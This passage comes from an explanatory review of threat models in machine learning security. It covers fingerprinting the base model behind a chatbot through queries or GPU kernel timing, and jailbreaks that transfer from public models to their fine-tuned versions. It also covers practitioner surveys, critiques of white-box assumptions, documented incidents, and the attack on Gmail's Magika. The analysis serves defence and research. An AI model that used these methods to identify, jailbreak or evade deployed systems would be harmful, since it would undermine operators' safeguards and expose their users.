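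Some methods need far fewer messages. Pasquini and colleagues distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy using eight queries, even when they did not know the system prompt. Their queries included requests that a model should refuse, because models word their refusals differently. The result mainly concerns released versions, so it is most useful against an owner who runs an unchanged copy. For derivatives, *AdaptPrint* (2026) reports tracing two LoRA versions of Llama 3.1 8B back to their source. This is encouraging for an attacker, but two models make a very small test. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports identifying base models with 98 per cent accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. If that holds for commercial chatbots, an owner could not prevent identification just by blocking strange questions.

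### When the true base is not on the list

A test that must choose from a fixed list will always be wrong if the true base model is not on it. *AgentTrace* (2026), which identifies the model behind an AI agent from the agent's tool calls and errors, defines its task as choosing from such a list. Pasquini and colleagues also used a fixed list to obtain their 95 per cent accuracy. They built a second version that converts a model's answers into a numerical signature and finds the nearest signature in a database. Users can add new models without retraining this version, and it may be able to recognise when a model is not in the database.

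Nikolić and colleagues' test can also return no match. Their collection with 57 candidates included the 148 models without a known parent, so its precision figures partly reflect how the test handles a missing base. The test depends on good comparison models. With only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent in the first collection and below 10 per cent in the second, which contained more specialised models.

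A low error rate per pair can also mislead an attacker who searches a long list. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated bases, the attacker checks 57 of them, and the errors are independent. If the true base is missing, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.99^{57} \approx 0.44.$$

The attacker would then often have a plausible name and no true match to compare it with.

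### Timing the graphics card

An attacker who can observe the hardware may be able to identify the base model without seeing the model's answers. *Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) identified base models from the timing of operations on a GPU. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, or *kernels*. Two models with the same architecture can use different kernels because their developers chose different software. In one test, Hugging Face's PyTorch version of BERT-large, a language model, ran 687 kernels, while NVIDIA's TensorFlow version ran 4,754. Fine-tuned models showed nearly the same pattern as their base models.

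The researchers plotted the start and duration of every kernel as a picture and trained an image classifier to identify the base model. They used 1,787 pictures from 70 pretrained models and 170 fine-tuned ones, keeping a fifth of the pictures for testing. The classifier identified the right base for 90.78 per cent of the test pictures, and its accuracy fell only slowly as they added timing errors. They don't say whether they kept all the pictures of a given model in the same set, so pictures of one model may have been in both the training and test sets. If so, the reported accuracy is higher than it would be for a new derivative.

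The attacker also has to record when each kernel starts and ends, which someone using the gardening chatbot over the internet can't do. Al Rafi and colleagues cite earlier studies that obtained such information from electromagnetic signals or from the connection between the processor and the graphics card. For their own tests, they ran the models on a card they controlled.

Even with perfect timings, some base models look alike. The English and French versions of BERT can have the same timing pattern if they come from the same publisher and use the same architecture. The researchers suggest telling such models apart with queries in different languages or with words that only one of them learned. An owner who moves a public model to a different serving program may also change its timing enough to hide the base, because the pattern depends heavily on the software.

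### Guessing from popularity

An attacker who has neither useful answers from the model nor access to its hardware can start with popular models. Downloads are heavily concentrated, so a short list covers many of the bases that owners are likely to consider. Identification studies also focus on popular models. Pasquini and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues chose public models by download count, and Al Rafi and colleagues required at least 100,000 downloads a month. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could identify an obscure base.

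A model's share of downloads is not the probability that a particular company uses it, even if downloads tracked deployments perfectly. The attacker usually knows something about the company, such as its budget, its language or the age of its product. Suppose 60 per cent of all chatbots use base A and 40 per cent use base B. The seed company has mentioned that its chatbot runs on one cheap graphics card, which is true of 10 per cent of the chatbots built on A and 60 per cent of those built on B. The probability that the company uses A is then

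$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = 0.2.$$

The base model that was once more popular is now less likely to be in use. Popularity figures also often cover a whole family, such as Qwen, so the attacker still has to work out which model file the target uses.

### What a wrong guess costs

A wrong guess makes a transfer attack less likely to succeed, but the attack may still work. *One Leak Away* studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give answers its safety training should prevent. The researchers prepared jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks transferred significantly better to a fine-tuned model from its own base than from unrelated models.

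If failed attempts do the attacker little harm, they can use attempts like these to identify the backbone. At the success rates that Musso and colleagues measured on the DINOv2 detector, an attacker who uploads 20 pictures for each candidate backbone can expect about 11 successes with the right one and two with a wrong one. This would probably work on the flower app, but not on a border scanner that allows only one attempt.

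A wrong base is much less useful for recovering exact weights. Al Rafi and colleagues combined their timing method with a form of Rowhammer that slowly reads bits from memory. About half the weights in a fine-tuned model were within 0.002 of those in its base, so the attacker could use the public file to fill in 85 per cent of the bits instead of reading them. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with one from a different base, less than 3 per cent of the weights were that close. An attacker who guessed the wrong base would therefore have to read most of the bits or fill in false values.

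They also used the recovered copy to prepare misleading inputs, which fooled the original model 90.62 per cent of the time. Inputs prepared with eight surrogates, which they had fine-tuned from randomly chosen bases using 18,000 of the original's answers, fooled it at most 38 per cent of the time. The gap overstates the effect of choosing the wrong base, because the recovered copy also had nearly all of the owner's private weights. A surrogate from the right base without those weights would be a fairer comparison.

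### Keeping the base secret

Owners can make identification harder by leaving the base model out of announcements, removing its name from network traffic and putting a false name in the system prompt. Al Rafi and colleagues suggest choosing GPU kernels at random each time the model runs, to disturb the timing pattern. Zhang and colleagues warn that an owner could weaken Stemma by detecting its test questions or changing the model's answers to them, because most of the questions come from one public collection. Neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against an owner who was trying to evade identification, so their accuracy figures do not apply to such an owner.

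Still, relying on this secrecy would be risky for an owner. An attacker can write new questions, and changing the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions may make it worse for customers. Pasquini and colleagues argue that effective countermeasures may be difficult or even impossible against an attacker with enough resources. Secrecy helps more against an attacker who gets no feedback from the chatbot and would otherwise have read the model's name in a blog post. It also makes an attacker spend time querying the chatbot, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

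Hiding the base also causes problems for other people. If researchers find a backdoor or illegally obtained training data in a public model, its users need to know which products are built on it. Nikolić and colleagues developed their test partly for this purpose, since even teams within one organisation may lack reliable records. An owner who alters answers to mislead attackers would also mislead an auditor who uses the same test. Customers may also want to know where the base came from or whether its licence permits the product. Cursor's silence about its base drew public criticism.

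The seed company could keep the base model's name off its website and give it privately to auditors and to customers who need it, which would preserve some of the security benefit without preventing an audit. But the Llama 3 licence would not allow this, so a chatbot built on that model has to be secure even against attackers who know which model it uses.

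## How often the attacker's assumed knowledge matches practice

Experiments can show what an attacker gains from knowing a base model or its finished weights, but not how many organisations face an attacker with that knowledge. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues studied this question by asking the people who build AI systems.

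### What practitioners reported

Between April and July 2023, the researchers used personal contacts, social media and online practitioner groups to recruit 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data. Each person answered about a single project. About half had models in production. The percentages below are shares of all 271, including the 70 who left some questions blank.

Of the participants, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned pretrained models from third parties, and 24.3 per cent used no third-party models. The rest used such models without fine-tuning, used them only during development, or did not answer.

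Far fewer gave outsiders access to the result:

| Part of the system | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| Deployed model | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Inputs (outsiders can send queries) | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

A white-box attacker needs both the model and a way to submit a doctored photograph. Only 4.1 per cent of participants reported a project that allowed both. Another 34.6 per cent reported one that met the conditions for a black-box attack.

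The 4.1 per cent is about 11 people. In a random sample of this size, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 2 to 7 per cent, but this sample was not random and leaned towards English speakers in Europe and North America.

In a separate breakdown, 7.4 per cent of participants let outsiders send inputs but showed them nothing, not even the outputs. (That breakdown does not quite match the totals above, so this group may overlap with the 34.6 per cent.) A spam filter can work like this if the sender never learns where an email ended up. An attacker gets no feedback from such a system, so a good surrogate is especially valuable.

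Owners who allowed queries tended to set either a very low limit or none. About 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100 queries over the model's whole time in service, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison need that many.

The reported share of projects that allow no queries is 36.5 per cent. However, the lowest answer in the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10", with no separate option for zero, so this group may include owners who allow a few. That is not enough for most black-box attacks, but it would let an attacker submit an image prepared on a surrogate model.

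### What the survey leaves open

Grosse and colleagues asked whether outsiders could get the deployed model, but not whether they could download the base model it was built on. The seed company would truthfully answer that its flower classifier is closed, even though anyone can download the ResNet-50 it was built on. Their figures could therefore miss most gray-box exposure of the kind that Arakelyan and colleagues studied.

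The question is ambiguous for companies that use unchanged copies of public models. A company that runs a public sentiment classifier on a private server might call the model closed, because nobody can reach the server, or open, because the same weights are on Hugging Face. If many such companies chose "closed", the true share of white-box exposure is higher than 4.1 per cent.

The survey could overstate the role of public models for other reasons. A "third-party" model may come from a vendor that never publishes its weights. Many of the projects probably did not use large neural networks, since about half had inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, while a small colour photograph has 150,528. The survey predates much of the recent growth in open language models.

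The most useful figure for gray-box attacks would be the share of projects that both fine-tune a third-party model and accept outsiders' queries. The paper does not give it, and the separate totals allow almost any value. If a share $a$ of projects does one thing and a share $b$ does the other, the share $s$ that does both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

With $a = 0.481$ and $b = 0.395$, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 39.5 per cent. It would be zero if the participants who fine-tuned were exactly those who kept their models closed to queries, who by coincidence also made up 48.1 per cent. It would be 39.5 per cent if every model open to queries were fine-tuned. If the two practices were unrelated, the overlap would be about 19 per cent, but there is no good reason to assume this. Companies might fine-tune mainly for products that customers use,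 which would raise the figure, or mainly for internal tools, which would lower it.

Grosse and colleagues asked the same people both questions, so their data could replace this range with a single number. They also asked whether people trained their models on their own servers or in the cloud, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

Later surveys cover related topics. The interviews in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cover industry professionals' worries and security policies, not who can access their models. Mozilla's 2026 survey suggests that open models have become common in new applications, but even a high rate of use can't narrow the range by itself.

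### The case against generous assumptions

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers know more than they would in practice, although all six kinds of attack they considered were possible in at least some projects. Other critics doubt that attackers would use these methods even where they could.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They examined a working system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), attackers had designed a few of the pages to fool the model, but none used a published adversarial attack. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

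Critics also cite intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker cannot access a deployed detector's gradients and that owners do not build these systems for outsiders to query. The measurements a detector takes from traffic also depend on one another, so unlike the pixels of a photograph, they cannot each be changed freely.

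Eykholt and colleagues examine one attack in detail to show how assumptions accumulate. The attack comes from the 2023 paper *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, in which a nurse or doctor wants to look at a patient's record without alerting a model that monitors the hospital's access log. The attacker has white-box access to the model and makes extra, innocent-looking requests to hide the improper one.

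A nurse would rarely have access to the security department's model. The attacker also needs to know much of the log, which contains about 82,500 requests a week. Thirty per cent of the log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for seven days would know of about 140. Someone in the IT department might have both the model and the log, but could probably bypass the monitoring.

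Many owners could also detect an attack while it is under way. Eykholt and colleagues ran PGD and the Square attack against a small image classifier and added a detector that compares each new picture with the last 50. These attacks are easy to recognise because they send long series of nearly identical pictures. The detector stopped 59 of 100 PGD attacks on an ordinary model and 93 of 100 on an adversarially trained one. Attackers could avoid it by sending enough harmless pictures in between, but they would need many more queries.

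This argument is strong for attackers who work through the owner's API but weak for those who test their attempts on their own machines, like the prankster with the insulting review. In the PGD test, the attacker had white-box knowledge but still sent each attempt to the monitored model, which a real attacker with a copy of the weights would have no reason to do. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring does not help against an attacker who submits an already finished input.

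The complaint that papers assume too much attacker knowledge applies to some areas of the field more than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 77 papers that study threats to AI agents and state what access the attacker has. Of these, 51.9 per cent assume a black-box attacker and 27.3 per cent assume no access to the model. Only 15.6 per cent assume white-box access and 5.2 per cent gray-box.

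### What documented incidents show

Eykholt and colleagues discuss four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems:

| Target | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a facial recognition company | A badly configured server exposed source code and passwords, with which an outsider could have downloaded details of the model | security researchers |
| Proofpoint, an email security company | The company put its model's scores in email headers, and outsiders used them to train a surrogate and evade the filter | security researchers |
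| Kaspersky's malware detector | Testers trained a surrogate on the detector's answers and used it to prepare files that evaded detection | the company's own researchers |
| China's tax system | Two people turned photographs into lifelike fake images, fed them to a face check through a modified phone, and issued false invoices | criminals |

Of the four cases, only the tax fraud was a crime, and the fraudsters did not need gradients or any knowledge of the model. In the other three, researchers demonstrated weaknesses that criminals could have used. The Clearview case supports a white-box assumption, but because of a leak rather than the company's use of a public model. None of the four, as Eykholt and colleagues describe them, depended on identifying a public base. Four selected cases cannot show how common any method is, but they give little support to the idea that attackers already exploit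 public models this way.

### Do laboratory models mislead?

Studies that assume realistic attacker knowledge may still attack unrealistic targets. Researchers usually attack models they trained themselves, often small ones trained on standard datasets of small images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 public image classifiers for *SecurityNet* to test whether results on such models hold more widely. Of these, 665 were *benchmark models*, mostly trained to be as accurate as possible, and 245 came from research on machine learning security.

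Security researchers' own target models were often less accurate than the benchmark models. On CIFAR-100, the targets in several well-known papers on model theft and membership inference averaged 69.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for the benchmark models.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to steal 389 benchmark models by training copies on their outputs. The attacker was well equipped, with half of the original training images and every score the target gave. On photographs of house numbers, the copies reached about 95 per cent of the originals' accuracy. On ImageNet they reached only about half, averaging 36.3 per cent against the originals' 73.1. A copy of one model with 146 million weights reached only 25.6 per cent. Within each task, the more accurate models were harder to copy.

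These results support the critics, but the attacker in the main tests trained each copy from scratch. An earlier study stole bird classifiers more successfully, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to both the copies and the targets having started from models pretrained on ImageNet. Failed attempts to steal models without a public base therefore offer limited reassurance to owners of models built on one.

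Their brief tests with adversarial images also need careful interpretation. When they used the fast gradient sign method with full knowledge of the weights, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for a small CIFAR-10 model but by only 16 for a much deeper model from the same family. Attacks prepared on a separately trained ResNet-18 usually reduced the target's accuracy by less than five points at the lowest strength. But this method is weak because it takes a single step, and a large model that withstands it may still fail against a better attack. The stronger attacks in the *PubDef* experiments, which drew on many public models, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero.

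Laboratory tests can also overstate how well an attack works. Membership inference barely beat guessing on most benchmark models for CIFAR-10, although earlier papers had reported much better results on that dataset. But on bird classifiers, one membership inference attack scored above 0.8 on almost every model, where guessing scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, a tool for finding backdoors. It raised false alarms for 20.9 per cent of the benchmark models for CIFAR-10, far more often than its developers had found on their own models.

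### Why defenders assume an informed attacker

People who test defences have a reason to assume the attacker knows a lot, regardless of what criminals usually know. A defence can appear to work merely because the tester used an attack that was not designed for it.

Suppose the owner of the two-pixel classifier $s = 4x_1 - x_2 - 1$ rounds each brightness to the nearest tenth before calculating the score. A tiny change to either pixel of the picture (0.5, 0.6) disappears in the rounding. The gradient is zero, so the fast gradient sign method gives no direction in which to move. The owner might conclude that the picture is safe.

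But the defence only hides the weakness from one method of attack. Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 and brightening the second by 0.1 still gives (0.4, 0.7), which scores −0.1 and changes the label from "tulip" to "poppy". An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, get (4, −1) as before, and find this change immediately.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the same fault in published work. It examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and its attacks circumvented seven of them. This is strong evidence that defences should be tested against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, but it doesn't show how often such attackers target real systems.

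Defenders also argue that secret model details leak. Clearview's server exposed the means to download its model details, apps include their model weights in every customer's copy, and flaws in Google's Vertex AI would have let an attacker use one deployed model to steal others. A defence that works only while the weights are secret could fail all at once after a leak.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers expect a defence to secure an isolated model almost perfectly, and so undervalue measures such as monitoring and query limits that would hinder most attackers. All 31 defences against doctored inputs in one widely used toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs, and none monitors a series of queries for suspicious behaviour.

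### A case where the assumption held

Gmail's malware detection is a rare example of a security system that used a public model and that outsiders could reach. It used Magika, Google's open-source neural network for identifying file types, to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, suspected that Gmail was running the public version. They sent several files through Gmail and saw behaviour similar to the public model's, and the weights were indeed identical.

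All four premises of the argument from deployment habits were true here. Gmail ran an unchanged copy of Magika, outsiders could find this out, everything in the public file carried over, and anyone could email an attachment. The researchers could therefore calculate gradients on their own copy and look for bytes they could change without damaging the file. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90 per cent of files in seven common formats.

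To test the whole system, they altered a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs missed. With Gmail's permission, they emailed it to their own account, after removing the ".pdf" ending to get past Gmail's other checks. Gmail delivered it, but a recipient's computer might not open a file without that ending unless the recipient helped. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, but not that it would have been reliable for a criminal.

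The researchers also measured how much running a replica of the model, retrained from different random numbers, would protect Gmail. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35 per cent of the time against the replica, down from 90 per cent. An attacker could regain much of that lost success by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Changing more bytes also helps, and has little downside for a malware author because the altered file does not have to look convincing to anyone.

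Google later deployed a stronger defence for Magika that Nasr and colleagues had developed. Even an attacker with ample resources then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The production model no longer matched the public one, so the original white-box attack stopped working. Publishing Magika had made the attack easier, but it also let researchers find the problem and help fix it.

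Nasr and colleagues agree with the critics that criminals very rarely use gradients, usually because easier methods work. They think Magika could be an exception, since writing malware that fools an advanced scanner is laborious, while misdirecting the file takes only a few bytes.

### Two uses of the same assumption

Much of the dispute comes from using "the attacker knows the model" both as a worst case for testing a defence and as a description of a likely attack.

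In a worst-case test, the tester has to show that the attack was strong and took full account of the defence, but not that such attackers exist. If the defence survives, the owner has good reason to trust it against weaker attackers using similar methods. If it fails, the owner learns that safety depends on something else, such as secret weights or a limit on queries, and needs separate evidence that this will hold. *PubDef* and ObfusBFA are deliberately built on secrets, so a fair test of either gives the attacker everything except the secret it relies on. The owner must then consider how that secret could leak and how quickly they could replace it. The seed company can change a random key overnight but may need weeks to move its chatbot to another base model.

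A claim about likely attacks needs an estimate, based on actual deployments, of how often all four premises hold for the same deployment. The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives evidence on some of the premises, and the Gmail case proves that all four can hold at once, but neither shows how often they do.

The claim also depends on what else the attacker could do. Let $p$ be an attack's chance of success, $G$ the gain and $C$ the cost. An attacker out for money will choose the method with the largest value of

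$$pG - C.$$

Suppose the fraudster with the cheap bulb stands to gain $1,000. A doctored photograph works half the time and takes $300 of effort, so it is worth $200 on average. Putting a stolen photograph of the expensive flower on the label works 40 per cent of the time and costs $5, so it is worth $395, and the fraudster has no reason to calculate a gradient. If the seed company starts checking for stolen photographs and cuts their success rate to 10 per cent, their value falls to $95 and the doctored photograph becomes the better choice.

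The evidence that real attackers use simple tricks therefore comes from conditions in which simple tricks work. It gives owners good reason to deal with those tricks first, but it is a weaker guide to what attackers will do once the simple tricks stop working. Incident records are also limited because victims can report only the attacks they notice. If the flower app misnames a doctored photograph, the company will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.
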